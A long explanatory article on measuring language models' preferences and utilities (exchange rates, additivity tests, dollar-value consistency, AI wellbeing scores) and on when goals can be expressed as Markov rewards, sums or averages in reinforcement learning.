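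Critics have also objected that the wording of the question is ambiguous. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. Suppose the options are that ten people in Nigeria recover from a terminal illness, or that ten people in the United States do. The model could treat this as a choice about whom to save, or it could treat each option as a piece of news and consider what else is probably true if it happened. Recoveries in a country with fewer hospitals might be better news about the world, so a model could pick them without valuing anyone's life more than anyone else's.

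One reply comes from the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, which translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options, rephrased the question, and put long software logs in front of it. The scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the scores don't just reflect superficial details of the prompt. It is weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because scores for a varied list of outcomes can correlate strongly even when the gap between two similar outcomes changes enough to turn an exchange rate of 2 to 1 into 10 to 1. Replacing "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" also doesn't settle whether the options are news or decisions.

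The team has also told critics that the rates come closer to 1 when the model reasons before answering. That is reassuring about decisions a model reasons through, but the published rates describe answers given without reasoning, because the model in the original experiments could reply only with "A" or "B". A hospital that wants to know how an AI system would allocate its beds should measure the rates under the conditions in which the system will work.

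### Two tasks in a row

An experiment published on an online forum tested whether scores add in GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of its twelve tasks came from a list Anthropic had published of the tasks Claude Opus 4 chose most and least often. The popular ones included designing a cheap water filter and inventing a deep-sea creature, and the unpopular ones included engineering a lethal virus and writing Holocaust denial. The other two tasks were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

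The models chose first between single tasks and then between sequences of two tasks. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each set of choices, fixing the score for doing nothing at 0. The experimenter then compared each sequence's score with the sum of the scores of its two tasks.

In both models, the utilities of the sequences correlated clearly with the sums of their tasks' utilities. This is weak evidence that utilities add, because the list consisted mostly of favourites and atrocities. A model that scored each sequence only by its worse task would also produce scores that correlate with the sums. The departures from the trend are more informative.

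For GPT-5 mini, the trend was curved. Sequences of the most disliked tasks scored higher than a straight line predicted, and sequences of fairly neutral tasks scored lower. The two fits have separate units, so a different slope wouldn't have mattered, but a change of unit can't explain a curve. An option containing one atrocity may already be about as bad as an option can get, so a second makes little difference. Or the model may reject all such options almost every time, in which case its choices barely determine how low their scores should be.

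For Claude Haiku 4.5, doing nothing scored below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Suppose writing a poem and inventing a sea creature each score 1, and doing nothing scores 0. If the values add, doing both should score 2. Diminishing returns could bring that down towards 1, but for the pair to score below 0, the second task would have to lower the total by more than 1. "Do nothing" may have a different meaning when the alternative is a long list of work. A developer who added up the single scores would expect Haiku to choose the two tasks, but it tends to choose doing nothing.

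The scores for single tasks weren't stable either. When the models could answer in free text, which let them refuse both options, every score kept the sign it had when they were forced to pick one, but some changed a lot in size. This small study of two models is weak evidence about language models in general, but it shows that the right test is easy to run.

### Do dollar values agree with each other?

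Adding utilities also requires each outcome to have a single score. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with money in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models short descriptions of people's preferences, such as a traveller caring mostly about a low fare, and asked what each person would pay. The answers are the models' estimates of other people's preferences. Developers already build such estimates into systems that search and choose for people.

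The models answered two kinds of question. One asked for the most the person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. The other offered two items at listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the two offers equally good. If every item has one dollar value, the two kinds of answer must agree.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $220, and at most $420 for one that costs $360. The first flight leaves the traveller $180 better off and the second $60 better off, so the second would have to be $120 cheaper to be equally good. If the model is asked directly how much cheaper the second flight would have to be and gives an answer of only $60, the two results differ by $60, or about 21% of the average price of the flights. Ford and colleagues call this comparison between the two kinds of question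 P2.

The other test, P1, uses only questions about pairs of offers. It compares the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third. If the traveller loses $50 in value by going from A to M and another $70 by going from M to B, they should lose $120 by going straight from A to B. The value of M cancels out of the sum, so every dollar-valued utility function passes P1, however strongly items such as a tent and a waterproof cover interact when someone has both.

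Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The table shows how often the two estimates disagreed by more than random variation in the answers would explain.

| Model | Direct answer against path (P1) | Pair question against single prices (P2) | P2 disagreements that reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
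| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The last column gives the share of all comparisons in which the model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one comparison out of eight.

When Ford and colleagues gave every item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers, Qwen had the largest remaining errors of any model on flights and hotels. It is therefore probably not the most consistent model here, although it appears to be. Its answers seem to vary so much from one attempt to the next that fewer of its contradictions can be distinguished from random variation.

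For flights and apartments, the remaining errors averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices, depending on the model, which seems tolerable for many purposes. For hotels, they averaged between 18.9% and 44.9%, or $104 to $247 a night. The hotel test was harsher because it used three room values to account for 23 answers, while the flight test used 19 values for 38 answers. The hotels were also unusual, with ratings as low as half a star and prices up to $1,000.

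Sums of many small steps were less accurate than sums of a few larger ones. In a supplementary test on four paths, splitting a change into sixteen steps instead of two raised GPT-5.5's average error from 5.8% of the price to 11.6%, and GPT-OSS's from 8.3% to 36.2%. Rounding may be part of the reason, because if a model values every slight improvement at a round $10, the errors add up over sixteen steps. Four paths are too few to establish a general rule, but the results are a reason for caution when valuing a large change by adding up small ones.

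All these tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else they get. One of the imaginary tenants wanted more space "while still staying within a reasonable rental budget", and such a tenant might sensibly give dollar answers that don't add up along a path. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from the dollar scale rather than the preferences. People also contradict themselves about prices, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But a developer who wants to add these dollar values needs a consistent dollar scale, whatever causes the contradictions.

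### The same options on different menus

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern without asking for dollar amounts. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For seven of the models, they could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter, so they didn't have to estimate those probabilities from repeated choices.

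They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six requirements:

- Completeness: the model picks one of the options on offer. Scores ran from 0.758 to 1.
- Monotonicity: it favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Every model scored 1.
- Continuity: as one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference on the way to preferring it. Every model scored 1.
- Transitivity: its choices don't go round in circles. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and every other model at least 0.957.
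- Reflexivity: it gives two identical portfolios the same probability. Scores ran from 0 to 0.836.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the first two. Scores ran from 0.122 to 0.920.

The low scores on the last two are worse than they may look. Qwen 3 14B's average reflexivity score was 0.001. In a single comparison, that score means odds of about 2,000 to 1 between two identical portfolios, only because of their labels or positions. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs an investor nothing, since the portfolios are the same. They also removed the effect from most of their other measurements by asking each question with the labels swapped and averaging.

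The independence failures are harder to dismiss. Gemma 4's average independence score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds between two portfolios changing by a factor of about 15 when a third portfolio that nobody should want is added to the menu. In these models the logarithm of the odds is the difference in utility, so the size of that difference depends on the other options. The order of the options mostly stays the same, but adding utilities also requires the sizes of the differences to be stable.

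The choices also fitted a simple formula. A portfolio's value was close to μ − βR, where μ is its expected return, R is the average of its squared return, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Taken literally, the formula implies that the values of portfolios don't add. For example, if two portfolios each have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and β is 0.004, a typical estimate, then each is worth 10 − 0.004 × 1,000 = 6, and their separate values sum to 12. Holding both, with the same amount of money in each, is worth 11.2 if their returns are independent, 4 if their returns are always equal, and 18.4 if one always rises above its average by as much as the other falls below.

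Developers may be able to change a model's utilities through training. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on new menus. Training also raised the model's reflexivity score from 0.836 to 0.987, but its independence score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Someone who needs a model with additive utility could presumably try the same approach, but would have to test bundles to see whether it worked.

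### A zero point for AI wellbeing

Totals over varying numbers of items also need a meaningful zero. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. They had models compare experiences, such as helping with code or dealing with an abusive user, and fitted a score to each kind. They call what the scores measure functional wellbeing, and leave open whether any AI system is conscious. Pleasant personal conversations score +2.30, coding and debugging +0.70, legal and compliance tasks +0.13, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to get round the model's safety training −1.63. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the research, these are Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores.

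Comparisons between pairs of experiences can't locate a zero, but behaviour might help. When researchers gave models a tool for ending the conversation, the models used it significantly more often in very negative conversations, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. This suggests that the negative scores aren't arbitrary. It doesn't locate the zero exactly, though, because ending a conversation is a choice between continuing and whatever comes next, and a person might leave even an enjoyable party to go somewhere better.

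Totals are very sensitive to where zero is set. If the true zero were 0.2 higher on this scale, a legal task would count as slightly bad for the model instead of slightly good, and a thousand of them would add up to a harm of 70 instead of a benefit of 130.

The Center for AI Safety compares models by its AI Wellbeing Index rather than by totals. The index is the share of a fixed set of interactions that are not confidently negative for the model. Each interaction counts as one or zero, so the index doesn't require a common unit or assume that the values of two experiences add. This makes it much easier to defend than a sum, especially for comparing models, since each model's scores have their own unit.

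However, the percentage doesn't reflect intensity. A hypothetical model with nine interactions at +0.13 and one at −1.63 would get 90%, while another with six at +2.30 and four at −1.13 would get 60%, if all the negative interactions count as confidently negative. Summing the utilities would reverse the ranking, since the totals are −0.46 and +9.28.

The word "confidently" may also affect the results. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #72* ranks Grok 4.20 highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest among the leading models, and reports that smaller models generally did better than larger ones. The smaller models may have better experiences, in the functional sense, or their scores may reflect less consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that less capable models choose less decisively. If confidence depends on how consistently a model chooses, a model that answers half at random will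 have few confidently negative experiences and will therefore appear happy.

Ren and colleagues also made images, which they call euphorics, that raise the scores as far as possible. These look like coloured static to people, but models ranked them above "cancer is cured". *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that showing them raised the share of positive experiences from 79.3% to 96.3%. So adding something pleasant to an interaction improves its score, but that would be true whether or not the values add. Testing for addition would require checking whether the same image improves a good conversation as much as it improves a bad one, and a percentage of positive interactions can't show that.

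### Rankings, trade-offs and totals

A capable model's ranking of outcomes is usually stable when a developer asks in one format and presents the options in both orders, unless two outcomes are nearly tied. A ranking is often all the developer needs. For example, to compare two possible working days for an AI agent, the developer can describe each day in full and ask which the model prefers, instead of scoring the individual tasks and adding the scores.

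Trade-offs need more care because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which change with the format of the question and the other options offered. A shopping assistant choosing between two flights should ask about them together, since that is the decision it faces. It should treat a $10 advantage as a tie if its answers typically contradict each other by $15. An exchange rate measured between 1 and 10 units shouldn't be used for a million.

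These experiments don't justify adding utilities into totals. Anyone who wants to do so should put the four outcomes from the coin-flip test into the same set of comparisons, so that their scores share a unit, and check whether the scores add. A few hundred pairs of tasks would show whether adding is roughly right for a given kind of task, and the queries would cost almost nothing.

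## When can a goal be written as a sum of rewards over time steps?

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step. Under this hypothesis, a developer whose robot keeps doing the wrong thing should look for a better reward, though a correct one may not exist if the hypothesis is false.

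The answer depends on how much of the past a reward may take into account.

### Rewards that depend on the whole past

A system's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Suppose someone's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Then every history has a utility, and we can set the reward for each step to the change in utility. Bowling and colleagues write this as

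r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If the utility goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The sum always comes out right, because every utility along the way is added once and subtracted once. In this sense, the reward hypothesis is true of anyone who satisfies the axioms.

However, this reward can be different for every history. If ten steps are possible, there are ten billion histories of length ten, and nobody can specify a reward for each. Developers usually use Markov rewards instead, which depend only on the latest step. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Markov rewards make dynamic programming possible. This method finds the best action in each state by working backwards from the values of the states that each action can lead to, so it doesn't need a record of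 how the system got there.

### The temporal indifference axiom

Bowling and colleagues found exactly what Markov rewards require. Besides the four axioms, preferences must satisfy a condition called temporal indifference.

The condition is easiest to understand when later rewards count in full. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get a week in the mountains or an evening at home. Before the toss, you must choose which of the two will start with a dull train ride. Temporal indifference requires you not to care which one you choose. You have a 50% chance of the train ride either way, so your choice only affects what comes after it. Someone who finds the ride easier to bear when it leads to the mountains violates the condition.

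If we replace the evening at home with nothing, this becomes the coin-flip test for generators and tents. One option is an even chance of getting both the ride and the mountains or getting neither, and the other is an even chance of getting just the ride or just the mountains. Temporal indifference is therefore the condition for adding, applied to a step and whatever follows it.

Many people care less about things that happen later, so the general version has a discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, for each step t. Putting t in front of two histories A and B should shrink the difference between them to γ(t) times what it was:

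u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

This equation is about how strong a preference is, but we can turn it into a statement about choices. Moving the negative terms across gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). If we then divide by 1 + γ(t), each side is the expected utility of a gamble. So the axiom requires indifference between these two gambles, for every A and B:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
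- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

These are fair coin tosses when the discount factor is 1. If it is 0.5, the history that comes after t gets a probability of 2/3 to make up for the delay.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal indifference if and only if there are a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that

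u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), the familiar discounted sum. As mentioned earlier, this fixes the reward except for its unit.

To prove this, we take A to be any history h and B to be the empty history. Temporal indifference then gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(empty) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). We can choose the zero of the utility scale, so we set u(empty) = 0. If we call u(t) the reward r(t), the equation becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Conversely, if this equation holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), and setting them equal gives back the axiom.

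The reward for a step is therefore the utility of a history that consists of that step alone. The step's discount factor can be calculated from the utility of repeating it, because u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). If one day at the beach has utility 10 and two days have utility 19, the discount factor is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the whole reward function this way, from gambles over histories of at most two steps. It works only if the preferences satisfy the axioms, since it doesn't check its answer against longer histories.

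The theorem covers most of the usual objectives because the discount factor can vary from step to step. A factor of 1 everywhere gives the plain total, and a constant such as 0.99 gives standard discounting. A factor of 0 excludes all later rewards, which is how an episode ends. For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy (a rule for choosing actions) as at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high at every horizon beyond some point. Two policies can't be ranked if their totals keep overtaking each other as the horizon grows.

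### When a step multiplies what follows

A weaker and very natural assumption gives almost the same equation. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call it memorylessness: if you prefer one future to another, you still prefer it whatever happened before you reached your present state. It follows that putting a step t in front of every future doesn't change how you rank them, or how you rank gambles between them. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to positive affine transformation. The utilities with t in front must therefore equal the original ones times a positive number, plus a constant:

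u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h).

The constant r(t) is the reward and m(t) is a reward multiplier. The multiplier can be more than 1 even when preferences are memoryless. Suppose a year of travel is worth 2 and a year of training is worth 1, but training triples the value of the career that follows. Two jobs are available, worth 4 and 3. You prefer the job worth 4 however you spend the year, so your preferences are memoryless. Yet choosing the option with the higher reward in each period, travel and then the job worth 4, gives a total of 2 + 4 = 6, while training followed by the job worth 3 gives 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

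That can't happen when values simply add. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum, and it forces every multiplier to equal 1. Bowling and colleagues instead use an axiom that allows multipliers up to 1. They show that this axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness if the multiplier γ(t) could exceed 1.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already derived a similar equation from seven axioms, and gave an example that no fixed discount factor fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Going down to the low path straight away is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and waiting one step first lowers either value by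 10.

With a fixed discount factor γ, waiting one step must lower the value by 1 − γ times the difference in value between leaving now and never leaving. On the middle path that difference is 80, so a loss of 10 requires γ = 7/8. On the high path it is 20, so the same loss requires γ = 1/2. No single discount factor fits both paths, but the preferences don't seem irrational, and using 7/8 on the middle path and 1/2 on the high path fits them exactly.

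Pitis also proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1, some reward makes the best policy optimal and gives it the right value. But that reward can still rank worse policies in the wrong order. At a discount factor of 0.9, it values staying on the high path at −30 and staying on the middle path at −20, when they are actually worth 50 and 0. This matters if an agent doesn't find the best policy. An agent that never learns to reach the low path would be trained to prefer the middle path to the high one.

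Meyer and Epstein had argued earlier that multipliers can't exceed 1, because repeating a step with a larger multiplier before something good would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that preferences only need to cover sequences that could happen, so nobody has to value playing the same opening pawn move forever in chess. This seems right. Even if one training course tripled the value of a career, it wouldn't follow that a hundred courses would triple it a hundred times.

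### When only the result matters

In some tasks only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges score the performance itself. They prove that utility in such tasks has the simpler form φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns each state a number called its potential. The reward for each step is the change in potential, so an agent that returns to its starting state earns a total reward of zero.

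Developers often make mistakes when they add rewards for progress. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and also tries to beat the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for getting slower, the best plan is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster forever, collecting a reward for each improvement. A runner who also loses points for getting slower gains nothing from this cycle.

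### Two halves of a vase

A museum wants a robot to bring both halves of a broken vase to the restorer, who can do nothing with only one. Let A be the step of delivering the left half and B the step of delivering the right half. The utilities are

u(A) = 0, u(B) = 0, u(A·B) = 1.

No Markov reward fits these utilities. The reward for a step is the utility of that step alone, so r(A) and r(B) are both 0. The recursion then gives u(A·B) = 0 + γ(A) × 0 = 0, whatever the discount factor. Temporal indifference fails because the museum would much rather gamble on getting both halves or neither than on getting one or the other, since only the first gamble could produce a vase.

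We can fix this by including in the description of each step which halves of the vase have already arrived. Delivering a half then gets a reward of 1 if the other half has already arrived and 0 if it hasn't, so the rewards add up to 1 exactly when the restorer has the whole vase. The reward is still Markov, because it depends only on the description of the latest step.

Someone has to keep track of that information, though not necessarily the robot. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to see more than the agent, so a curator with a checklist could give the correct reward. But a robot that can't tell whether the left half has arrived won't know which half to fetch next, so it may need the checklist too.

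How much memory this takes depends on the goal. If a statue is delivered in twenty different pieces, over a million different sets of pieces could have arrived so far, and we would need a separate state for each set if their values followed no pattern. For a wall of twenty identical bricks, we only need to know how many have arrived.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest sufficient memory for tasks with a fixed number of periods. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows, and would still be equivalent after any shared next step. For example, histories with the same number of bricks merge. If someone's enjoyment of dinner depends on past meals only through a running average of their quality, all lists of meals with the same average merge,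 and the memory is a single number. If every detail of the past matters, nothing merges and the memory has to be the whole history.

Haskell's framework allows the value of the present and the value of the future to combine in ways other than a sum, as long as the combined value can be calculated one period at a time. The theory therefore covers people whose attitude to risk changes with experience. However, it assumes we already know how the person would compare every plan after every possible history, so we can use it to work out which details to remember only once we know a great deal about what they want.

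### A simple task with no Markov reward

Markov rewards can have trouble with goals about behaviour as well as with objects that come in pieces, like the vase. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, where any of the four directions will do. If the state is just the robot's location, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

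A smaller example makes the reason clear. A delivery robot alternates between two streets whatever it does, and it should either keep left on both or keep right on both. A Markov reward scores its behaviour on each street separately, so the value of a policy is one number for the first street plus another for the second. Therefore

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left).

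The values of the two good policies add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones, so the good policies can't both be better than both bad ones. This is still true with discounting. We can again solve the problem by adding memory. If the state includes the side the robot used last, the reward can penalize switching.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed a lot from each other. The examples therefore aren't isolated cases, but the result is weak evidence about how often developers will run into the problem, because people don't choose goals by picking policies at random.

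A goal that consists of following a single policy is much easier to express. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the reward can be +1 for the action the policy recommends and −1 for any other. But to write down that reward, a developer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little for the system to learn.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it, with later occurrences discounted. Requiring good policies to have higher values than bad ones therefore gives a list of linear inequalities, which computers can solve easily. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. This is a serious limitation because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no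 single reward that works in both.

### Replacing the sum

Instead of changing the rewards or the state, we can combine the rewards differently. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, observe that reinforcement learning algorithms don't really need a sum. They need a total that can be calculated one reward at a time, and many other summaries have this property. For example, the discounted maximum satisfies

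max[r₁, r₂, r₃, …] = max(r₁, γ · max[r₂, r₃, …]),

which is the usual recursion with "take the larger" in place of "add". Some summaries need more than one running number. To calculate a mean, the algorithm keeps track of both the total and the number of steps, and divides at the end.

The choice can change which behaviour is best. Here are three possible runs of a search for a new drug, where each reward is the effectiveness of a compound and there is no discounting.

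| Rewards | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 5, 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

A drug company should use the maximum reward, since it will sell only the best compound. An engineer worried about the weakest link in a network would use the minimum. Tang and colleagues also handle the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average returns with how much they vary, and use it to choose a portfolio.

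These alternatives are harder to handle than sums when outcomes are random. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, but the expected value of a maximum is not generally the maximum of the expected values. If two independent experiments each have an even chance of yielding 0 or 10, the best result is 10 three times out of four, so its expected value is 7.5, while each experiment alone has an expected value of 5. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for maximising the best reward used the maximum of the expected values in place of the expected maximum. It would have chosen a compound certain to score 6 over the two experiments.

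Even when the goal is to maximize the best score rather than the sum, a policy still needs to remember the best score so far, because the right choice can depend on it. Suppose the company can run one last experiment, choosing between a compound that is certain to score 6 and one with a 20% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise 0. If it has found nothing so far, the certain 6 is better, because the gamble's expected score is only 2. If it already has a compound that scores 8, another 6 wouldn't help, and the gamble raises the expected maximum to 8.4.

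If we store the best score so far, we can write the maximum as a sum of rewards. We set the reward for each experiment to the amount by which it beats the previous record, or zero if it doesn't. Scores of 3, 5 and 2 then give rewards of 3, 2 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 5. This is the change-in-utility reward from the beginning of the section, except that we store a single number instead of the whole history. The new recursion can still be convenient, because developers can keep the rewards they already have.

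### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They agreed that maximising a single number could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argued that intelligent agents have several objectives and should receive a separate reward for each.

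They argue that maximizing a weighted sum rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third, the compromise, scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always gets a weighted sum of 4, and at least one of the other two gets 5 or more. The compromise therefore never has the highest weighted sum, although many passengers would choose it.

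This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against single numbers. A passenger's utility might be the smaller of the two totals, which makes the compromise worth 4 and both extremes worth 0. We can turn that utility into rewards by keeping track of both running totals and making each step's reward the change in utility.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. These violate continuity, because no chance of an accident, however small, would be acceptable in exchange for a faster journey. No utility function represents such preferences between gambles. But few people have them, since a passenger who strictly put safety first would never take a taxi to save time.

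Goals that limit an average are a more realistic problem. For example, a company may want as many deliveries as possible while averaging at most two dents per day.

| Plan | Deliveries | Dents | Deliveries when mixed with the gentle plan | Dents when mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Gentle | 5 | 0 | – | – |

The company prefers the careful plan to the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. But if the company mixes each plan with the gentle one by tossing a coin, both mixtures meet the limit, and it prefers the mixture with the fast plan. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that no reward can represent such a goal, however much of the history it depends on. If the company cared about the actual number of dents each day instead of the average, its preferences could satisfy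 the axioms.

Popular training methods also violate independence. Many add a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which helps systems explore. If two actions are each worth 5, a system that picks between them at random might value the choice at 5.7, although the average is 5. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) defends the bonus by applying independence only to the environment's randomness and treating the extra 0.7 as the value of being able to choose. This makes the bonus coherent, but a developer still has to decide whether the system should value being able to choose.

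Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that Markov rewards can't express several natural classes of tasks, including some with multiple objectives and some that involve avoiding risk. If the reward hypothesis is that Markov rewards can express every goal, they are right that it is false. Someone who accepts the four axioms can reply that the goals Markov rewards can't express either need more memory or are irrational.

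That reply is least convincing for completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes down a reward has to put values such as happiness and justice on the same scale, and so rank them, even though some philosophers think they can't be compared.

Silver and his co-authors preferred a single reward partly because they saw it as the general problem, with tasks that have several objectives as special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a list of rewards is the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. That is mathematically correct, but a list of rewards doesn't determine what an agent should do when its objectives conflict. This requires some way of resolving the conflict, and if the resulting preferences satisfy the four axioms, a single utility can represent them.

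The best argument for keeping rewards separate is practical, and it holds even if a single utility exists. An agent that receives only a total reward of 7 can't tell how much came from speed and how much from comfort. If passengers start to care more about comfort, that agent has to learn again from new rewards, while an agent that kept the two separate can change the weights and reuse what it has learned.

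## When is it justified to average reward over episodes and tasks?

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average return over many episodes. An average ignores how the returns are spread, so an agent that always scores 5 is rated the same as one that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise.

If the return is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of an episode, someone facing a single episode should be indifferent between agents with the same average return. But many returns are totals of things that developers can count, such as points or broken rules, and people may care how much those totals vary across episodes.

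### One violation in every episode, or ten in every tenth

Two robots clean an office at night, and each night is an episode. Robot A breaks one rule every night. Robot B breaks ten rules every tenth night and none on the others. Both average one violation a night.

Suppose the office tolerates one violation a night, so a night has utility 1 if it has at most one violation and 0 otherwise. We can take the utility of the average number of violations, or average the utilities of the individual nights. The table shows both results for this office and for one that tolerates no violations.

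| Violations tolerated per night | Utility of the average, A and B | Average utility, A | Average utility, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The utility of the average is the same for both robots. Their average utilities can differ, and which robot's is higher depends on how much harm violations do in the office. A is better if one violation is harmless and ten are a disaster, but B is better if any violation ruins the night, because B has none on nine nights out of ten.

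Averaging before or after applying the utility function gives the same result if utility is linear, meaning that each violation lowers utility by the same amount however many came before it. Otherwise, an expected-utility maximiser who cares about what happens each night should average the utilities. Taking the utility of the average makes sense when good and bad episodes offset each other. For example, if the office has a yearly electricity allowance, a wasteful night does no harm as long as later nights make up for it.

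### Training agents to respect a limit in every episode

In August 2026, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game, and added rules that made it harder to score points. One rule forbade killing harmless creatures such as cows. Another allowed eight units of wood per episode and counted every further unit as a violation. (A third rule, about attacking distant enemies, told them little because agents hardly ever broke it anyway.)

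They compared four training methods. Two of them subtract a penalty for each violation, and one of these can also end the episode. The third adjusts the penalty during training until the average number of violations falls within a limit. The fourth gives each episode the utility

u = g × (game score) − c × (violations),

where g is close to 1 if the episode stays within its limit and close to 0 if it doesn't. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this utility, and the agent can see its totals so far.

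The table compares three agents on the rule against killing. An agent with no penalty had an average return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes.

| Training method | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
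| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The large gap between the first and last rows is partly misleading, because the agent with the fixed penalty also committed almost twice as many violations per step and would be expected to have more bad episodes. The first two agents are a fairer comparison because their returns and violation rates are nearly equal, and the difference between them is real but small. The difference was much larger for the wood rule, where 10% of episodes had more than one violation under the per-episode utility and 55% under the limit on the average. However, the first agent had little to gain from extra wood under its utility function, which may explain some of that difference.

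Singh and colleagues also gave a fixed-penalty agent the same running totals, and its worst episodes were no better than those of similar agents without the totals. So the improvement seems to come from the objective, not the extra information.

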